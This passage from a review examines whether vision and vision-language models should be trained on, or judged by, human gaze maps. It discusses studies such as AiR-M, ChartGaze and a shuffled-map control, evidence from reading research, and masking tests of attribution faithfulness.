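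Reich and Schultz built a stricter test that keeps the question but changes the relevant object in the image description the model receives, for instance from a cat to a dog or a bird. UpDown's accuracy fell from 40.1 per cent on the original questions to 16.3 per cent on the altered ones. After training on image descriptions corrected to contain the relevant objects accurately, it reached 64.4 per cent on the altered questions but only 41.7 per cent on the originals. An ordinary test would have shown almost none of this improvement. None of the models compared was trained on human maps, so it remains open whether HINT would do better than random regions on such a test.

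### Object annotations for each step

Chen and colleagues compared human-like maps with annotated objects on GQA. Their method, AiR-M, predicts a reasoning operation and an attention map for each step of a question. Its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\theta\sum_t L_{\alpha_t}+\phi\sum_t L_{r_t}$$

where $L_{\alpha_t}$ compares the attention at step $t$ with the annotated objects for that step, and $L_{r_t}$ compares the predicted operation with the correct one. The targets come from GQA's annotations rather than from the gaze recordings in AiR-D.

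| Added supervision | UpDown, GQA test-dev | MUTAN, GQA test-dev |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.31% | 50.78% |
| Human-like maps (HAN) | 49.96% | 48.76% |
| Objects mined from text descriptions | 52.96% | 51.46% |
| Objects and operations for each step (AiR-M) | 53.46% | 51.81% |

HAN lowered the accuracy of both models and moved UpDown's attention away from the relevant objects. On "relate" operations, the AiR-E score, which measures attention to those objects, fell from 2.448 to 0.923 with HAN and rose to 2.862 with AiR-M. Chen and colleagues point out that HAN has to cover all the relevant regions with a single map, which spreads attention widely. HAN's maps are also a network's predictions of mouse strokes, so the result does not show that recorded gaze would be equally harmful.

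The gain from AiR-M depends on supervising operations as well as object locations. With terms for both operations and attention, UpDown's accuracy was 53.46 per cent. Without the operations term it was 50.33, and without the attention term it was 50.01, both below the model with no added supervision. With a single attention map for all steps, accuracy was 52.84, so most of the gain did not depend on the order of the steps.

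Another method, AiR-C, also penalises attention to likely distractors, objects that other questions about the same image often mention. It reached 53.74 per cent, compared with 52.96 per cent for supervision with the relevant objects alone.

These comparisons can show that one set of targets works better than another, but they can't fully separate the effect of the targets' content from the effect of the added terms. HAN and AiR-M differ in their targets, loss functions and network design. Training AiR-M with the correct operations but randomly chosen objects would show how much the object locations contribute.

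### Gaze on charts

Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025), in *ChartGaze*, trained vision-language models on real eye-tracking data. They recorded 32 students answering yes/no questions about bar, line, area and pie charts, which gave 4,638 gaze maps. They used 3,716 for training and held out 922.

Their loss adds a weighted squared error to the usual language loss:

$$L=L_{\text{language}}+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(G_i-A_i)^2}{1.1-G_i}$$

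Here $G_i$ is the gaze map at pixel $i$, $A_i$ is the model's attention averaged over its early layers, and $N$ is the number of pixels. An error where people looked most ($G_i=1$) counts 11 times as much as an equal error where nobody looked ($G_i=0$).

| Model | Language loss only | With gaze loss | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.58% | 63.77% | 1.19 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.91% | 65.45% | 1.54 |
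| InternVL2-8B | 65.36% | 67.92% | 2.56 |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.49% | 72.67% | 0.18 (not significant) |

The largest gain amounts to about 24 of the 922 questions. Agreement with gaze increased much more. For InternVL2-8B, the correlation between attention and gaze rose from -0.017 to 0.417.

Salamatian and colleagues then masked the parts of the charts that people had looked at. This lowered InternVL2-8B's score by 8.00 points when the model had been trained with gaze data and by 5.22 points when it had been trained with the language loss only, which suggests that the gaze-trained model relied more on those parts. But the gaze-trained model also lost more when they masked the rest of the chart, 4.20 points against 2.51. Blurring gave clearer support, because the gaze-trained model lost more than the other model only when they blurred the parts people had looked at.

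The comparison model had no attention loss, so the experiment cannot show whether the gains came from the human gaze in the maps or from a general effect of adding a loss term. Some of the results are consistent with regularization. The gain for InternVL2-8B grew to 3.86 points with a quarter of the training data, which may mean the added term reduced overfitting, though gaze could also be more useful when there are fewer examples. On the separate ChartQA test, the gaze loss only reduced the drop in accuracy caused by fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a modified version of the dataset, the same model's accuracy fell from 83.28 per cent to 77.25 without the gaze loss and to 79.85 with it.

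The gain also depended on the details of the loss. With three other loss functions, TinyLLaVA's accuracy was 60.4 to 62.4 per cent, below the 62.58 per cent it reached without gaze. Using attention from the last ten layers instead of the first ten gave 60.2 per cent, and using all layers gave 57.3 per cent. A wider blur raised the correlation with gaze from 0.391 to 0.490 but lowered accuracy to 61.49 per cent. The dataset has only training and validation sets, so Salamatian and colleagues presumably compared these settings on the same questions they used for the final results.

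Training with gaze maps from other charts would be a simple control. These maps would still reflect the general habits of chart readers, such as looking at titles and axes, but would have no link to the particular chart and question.

### A shuffled control for a vision transformer

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, ran a shuffled control of this kind on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies photographs. The human maps came from SALICON, so they record mouse movements and not fixations. Knights trained one copy of the model on the matching map for each of 10,000 photographs and another on maps from different photographs. Both copies had the loss

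$$L=L_{\text{distill}}+D(H\parallel A)$$

The first term penalises changes to the final vector the model uses for classification, compared with an untuned copy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human map $H$ and the model's attention $A$, which is computed by multiplying attention through all layers.

The model trained on matching maps agreed with the human maps significantly better than either the shuffled control or the untuned model did on all five measures. Knights also compared how much attention, relative to area, the models gave to different kinds of object. Positive values in the table mean that, relative to area, a model attended more to people and animals than to other objects, or more to small objects than to large ones.

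| Preference for | People | Untuned model | Shuffled maps | Matching maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and animals | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Small objects | 0.030 | -0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

Shuffled maps produced about half of the change in the first row and two fifths of the change in the second. Comparing only with the untuned model would have made both changes look entirely like effects of the matching maps. The shuffled maps keep the centre bias of the human data, so the remaining difference depends on whether each map matches its photograph.

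Classification accuracy stayed the same on ordinary, distorted and unusual photographs. Knights presents this as human-like attention achieved without hurting performance, but the first term of the loss directly rewards the model for keeping its output unchanged. The method did not work on ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and whose accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent.

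Knights's control can distinguish the effect of image-specific content from a general effect of the added loss, but only for the attention maps, because accuracy did not improve. It also does not show that the content has to come from people. Outlines of the objects in each photograph are also image-specific, and training on them might produce similar preferences.

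## Should a model use what people look at?

Researchers who judge a model's map by its agreement with gaze rely on an argument with four steps, though they rarely spell it out:

1. People process what they look at.
2. What they process is the evidence for their answer.
3. A model should use the same evidence.
4. The model's map shows what the model used.

If all four are true, a mismatch between a map and human gaze shows a fault in the model; otherwise, it may have another cause.

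### Do people process what they look at?

The psychologists Just and Carpenter made the classic version of this claim for reading in 1980. As Kliegl et al. (1982) summarise it, the eye-mind assumption is that readers process only the word they are looking at. The immediacy assumption is that they finish all possible processing of a word before their eyes leave it. If both were true, the time readers spend looking at a word would directly measure how long they take to process it.

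Kliegl et al. objected that the supporting data did not separate perceptual causes from linguistic ones. In their own recordings, the time spent on a word varied mainly with the number of fixations, and much less with how long each fixation lasted. A long word may need a second fixation simply because some of its letters fall outside clear vision.

People can also attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. Even E-Z Reader allows for this, since separate stages trigger eye movements and shifts of attention. According to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, rival models such as SWIFT and OB1-Reader assume that readers process several words in parallel.

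Experiments show that readers begin processing a word before they look at it. In these experiments, the screen shows an altered word until the eyes cross an invisible boundary, then switches to the correct one during the saccade, when readers usually can't notice the change. Readers process the word faster if the preview was correct than if it was altered. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* reports some benefit even from previews that share only letters or sounds with the word.

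Something similar happens with pictures. *An oscillatory pipelining mechanism supporting previewing during visual exploration and reading* describes an experiment in which some objects did not fit the scene, such as a tube of toothpaste in a living room. While people were still looking at one object, their brain responses differed depending on whether the next object they looked at fit the scene.

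Preview also helps to explain why readers skip words. According to *Co‐Registered Eye‐Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context*, readers decide to skip a word after partly identifying it from a distance, and they skip expected words more often than anomalous ones. However, *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading*, an analysis of 1.5 million words and 108 readers, found that word recognition strongly affected how long people looked at a word but not whether they skipped it. Skipping is therefore a poor guide to what readers have recognised, and a reading time of zero doesn't mean they missed the word.

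People can also look at words without taking them in. Hooge and colleagues cite estimates that mind-wandering takes up as much as half of waking life. In mindless reading, word frequency and predictability seem to have no effect on eye movements, according to *Spontaneous Cognition and Epistemic Agency in the Cognitive Niche*. A more cautious meta-analysis, *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, identifies more skipping and fewer fixations per word as possible signs of mind-wandering, but calls for more research on whether readers become less sensitive to the words themselves.

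A looser version of the eye-mind assumption is still reasonable. People who look at something for a while during a task have usually processed it, and averaging over many people reduces the effect of a few whose minds wandered. Gaze is much less reliable for identifying what people did not process.

### Is what people process their evidence?

Visual search shows the difference between looking at something and relying on it. In the recordings Zhang used, people made two or three fixations on average when the object was in the scene, and a median of five when it was absent. The places they checked are evidence in a sense, because an empty table is a reason to think there is no bottle on it. But if the bottle then turns up on a shelf, the earlier look at the table contributes nothing to the answer "yes". A gaze map does not distinguish between these two cases.

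A fixed viewing time adds fixations that may be unrelated to the answer. In AiR-D, every image stayed on the screen for three seconds, even if a participant had found the answer after one. People also look longer at difficult material, as when readers studied the architect's surname while looking for the date a bridge opened. Because gaze maps for different questions about the same image overlap heavily, much of each map cannot be evidence for one particular answer.

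Gaze maps are better at including the relevant evidence than at excluding everything else. In VQA-MHUG, people answered almost as well when they saw only the regions others had looked at, but that check did not test whether a smaller part of those regions would have been enough.

### Should a model use the same evidence?

A person has to choose what to see sharply, but a standard vision-language model can combine weak evidence from the entire image. To estimate the time of day, for example, it can use the light, the length of the shadows and the clothes people wear. People could use the same cues, but they may look at a clock instead. An image can also have several regions that are each enough for the correct answer, so a model that uses a different region from people is not necessarily wrong.

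The best reason to want a model to use the same evidence as people is that models often learn shortcuts. Suppose most photographs of lorries in a training set come from one agency and carry its watermark. A model can recognise these lorries by the watermark and then fail on photographs from elsewhere. People would look at the lorry, so comparing the model's evidence with human gaze could reveal the problem.

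However, the watermark is poor evidence because its link with lorries does not hold in other photographs, regardless of whether people look at it. A texture in a medical scan could be good evidence even if no doctor had ever noticed it. The direct test of whether a model relies on the watermark or the background is to change that feature and check whether the answer changes, which requires no gaze data. Gaze is useful here only for indicating which features are likely to be reliable, and an outline of the lorry would often work just as well.

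### Do better models agree more with people?

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared people with 84 networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Among the most accurate networks, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. If the evidence people use were the best available, agreement should have risen with accuracy.

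The human maps came from two online games. In both, a player clicked on the parts of an object that seemed important for recognising it, and a partner tried to name the object from those parts alone. The partner was another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. The maps record deliberate choices rather than eye movements, which is also true of the mouse maps in VQA-HAT.

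Fel and colleagues used rank correlation to compare the ClickMe maps with gradient maps from the networks. Maps from two halves of the players correlated at 0.66, which served as the human ceiling. The closest network, DenseNet121, reached 38 per cent of this ceiling, a correlation of about 0.25. Agreement was lower among more accurate networks. ConvNext had the highest accuracy, 85.8 per cent, but reached only 22 per cent of the ceiling, the same as BagNet33, which had 63 per cent accuracy.

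The ClickMe maps could partly reflect the neural network that players had as a partner, since players might have learned to click on what it recognised. But this cannot explain the whole result, because the same trade-off appeared in Clicktionary.

Centre bias is a more serious concern. Fel and colleagues also scored the average ClickMe map, which is the same for every image, and only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher. Some of the decline among accurate networks could therefore reflect a weaker preference for the middle of the image. The study did not correct the networks' scores for this.

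The gradient maps are another possible cause, because their quality may vary with the network's design. Smoothness alone seems unlikely to explain the ranking, since blurring did not change the order of the four captioning models that Christian and colleagues trained. However, four models are only weak evidence about 84 classifiers.

Fel and colleagues also ran a test that needs no attribution map from the networks. They revealed between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels in each Clicktionary image and asked 199 people whether it showed an animal. Each image appeared for 400 milliseconds, and people had to answer within 550. The researchers gave the networks the same partial images and compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the image became visible. Again, the more accurate networks were less like people, and the closest match was BagNet33.

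A network can agree closely with people without losing accuracy. Fel and colleagues trained four networks with an extra loss, the neural harmonizer, which compares a network's gradient map with the human map at several levels of blur. For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent of the ceiling, and accuracy improved by 4 per cent. But the study had no control trained on random or shuffled maps, so it is unclear whether the human information in the maps caused the gain in accuracy.

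Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the argument to brain recordings in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They tested how well the internal activity of several hundred networks predicts the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. As networks became more accurate at classifying images, their predictions of neural responses improved at first and then got worse. On an established benchmark, the decline began at about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies ImageNet photographs more accurately than people, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small network from 2019.

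Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks have learned strategies that differ from those of primates, such as using background textures or labels visible in the photograph. They suggest these strategies may be valuable for tasks like medical image analysis, though they make the networks poorer models of vision. The brain result does not depend on attribution maps, so it complements the study by Fel and colleagues. But the trend lines follow the networks that best match the neurons at each level of accuracy, so the lines do not describe a typical network.

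Other researchers have found a plateau instead of a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks from scratch under controlled conditions, because ready-made networks differ in too many ways at once. They summarised the effect of computing power on agreement with two curves:

$$S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06},\qquad S_{\text{brain}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

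Here $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, and a score of 1 is the highest possible agreement. The brain score levels off at 0.48. The behaviour score, which measures whether networks and primates confuse the same objects, keeps rising towards 1, but according to the formula, halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

A model's behaviour can become more human-like even if the evidence it uses does not. For example, a network and a person may both mistake a wolf for a dog, the person because of the face and the network because of the fur. Gokce and Schrimpf's result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that the image regions important to models diverge from those important to people.

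*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) also found that agreement with the brain levels off, across eight datasets and several kinds of brain recording. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) seems to conflict with this, reporting that better-performing vision models match the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.53. But the correlation across models of all quality levels can be positive even if agreement falls among the best ones.

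The evidence that agreement with people plateaus is stronger than the evidence that it declines, but either undermines the claim that a good model must use what people use. For text, too, probabilities from larger language models often fit reading times worse than those from smaller ones. Lower agreement is not necessarily progress, however. Fel and colleagues note that the most accurate networks may partly be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, and measuring agreement with people cannot show whether a network has found a shortcut or a better strategy.

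### Does the map show what the model used?

Jacovi and Goldberg give two reasons why agreement with people is no evidence of faithfulness. First, people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. Second, an explanation has to be faithful even when the model is wrong, and a standard based on what people consider the right evidence fails then.

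Suppose a model miscounts the cups on a table because it includes a bowl in the count. A faithful attribution map would highlight the bowl, but people who counted correctly may hardly have looked at it. A researcher who chose attribution methods by their agreement with gaze would reject the method that revealed the mistake.

Plausible maps are sometimes faithful, as in Shen's tests on VQA-HAT. Gaze can be an easy substitute for a test of faithfulness, but only if the model relies on the same regions as people, and whether it does is usually what the researcher wants to find out.

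Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that heat maps rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute to the answer independently. This is false for a question about whether two objects have the same colour, since neither object helps answer it without the other. They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and they recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input.

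An attention map can pass a causal test without human data. *Gaze Heads* (2026) examines attention heads that track what a vision-language model is describing, so "gaze" here means the model's gaze. Changing where these heads could attend redirected the description in up to 64.0 per cent of cases for the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 and 62.7 per cent for the 8-billion version. Changing other heads in the same layers had much less effect. The smaller version required changes to 50 heads and the larger to 140, so a map from any single head would miss most of the mechanism.

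### One question and four possible results

Suppose a photograph shows a café, and the question is whether it is open. Most people look at the "Open" sign on the door, but two customers are also sitting by the window. The model answers "yes", and its map highlights either the sign or the customers.

| | The model used the sign | The model did not use the sign |
|---|---|---|
| **The map agrees with gaze and highlights the sign** | The map is plausible and correct about the sign | The map is plausible but misleading |
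| **The map disagrees with gaze and highlights the customers** | The map is misleading, and the model used the same evidence as people | The map may be faithful, and the model used different evidence |

Comparing the map with gaze only identifies the row. To identify the column, one can blur the sign and ask again. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the model's answer for the full image and $p(x\setminus R)$ its probability with region $R$ masked, the effect of the region is

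$$\Delta_R=p(x)-p(x\setminus R)$$

The next table gives invented probabilities of "yes" for three models. A piece of wall as large as the sign is blurred to check whether blurring alone disturbs the model.

| Blurred part | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A piece of wall | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| The sign | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| The customers | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
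| The sign and the customers | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Blurring the sign lowers model A's probability by 0.52, so model A belongs in the left column. It lowers model B's probability, which depends on the customers instead, by only 0.02. If both models' maps highlight the sign, they agree equally well with gaze, but only model A's map is correct.

Model C shows why masking one region is not always enough. It can answer "yes" from either the sign or the customers, so blurring only the sign lowers the probability by just 0.03, which makes model C look like model B. The probability drops sharply when both are blurred. Showing only the sign would also distinguish the two models, since model C would still answer "yes" and model B would not.

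Masking shows what a model used, but not whether it should have used it. One way to test that is to change the sign to "Closed" and leave the customers where they are. Model B would still answer "yes", which would be wrong if the customers were only finishing their coffee. This shows, without any gaze data, that model B's evidence is unreliable.

### Where gaze is useful

Gaze can still help researchers decide what to test. On a 14 by 14 grid, masking each cell takes 196 runs of the model per image, and masking every pair of cells takes another 19,110, while masking the region people looked at takes only one. If a map consistently disagrees with gaze, researchers have good reason to inspect the model, and they might discover a watermark. Agreement doesn't justify skipping the inspection, because the misleading map in the upper right of the café table also agrees with gaze.

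Gaze also has an advantage over written explanations and marked regions because eye trackers record it while people do the task. People don't have to explain how they reached an answer, which helps because they may not know which details influenced them.

Gaze is the right standard when the aim is to predict human behaviour. It then doesn't matter whether people looked at the best evidence or whether the model works internally like a person. Zhang suggests that predicting where people would look could help automated driving systems monitor places where hazards may appear, though this would first need testing on moving scenes.

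Gaze can also show what a person means. *IRIS* (2026) gave vision-language models ambiguous questions about images, together with the user's fixations from one second before to one second after they began to speak. Knowing where the user was looking makes a question such as "What is that?" much clearer. Accuracy improved for all the models tested. Gaze is part of the question here, so the experiment does not depend on the assumption that people look at the evidence for an answer.

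Developers may also want maps that users find easy to follow, and agreement with gaze is a reasonable measure of that. But such maps may not help people make better decisions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, describes a case in which one attribution method strongly improved participants' performance, while two others worsened it by highlighting too few or too many places. In several other studies, the choice of method made no difference. In one, people judged the age of faces equally accurately with normal and distorted maps.
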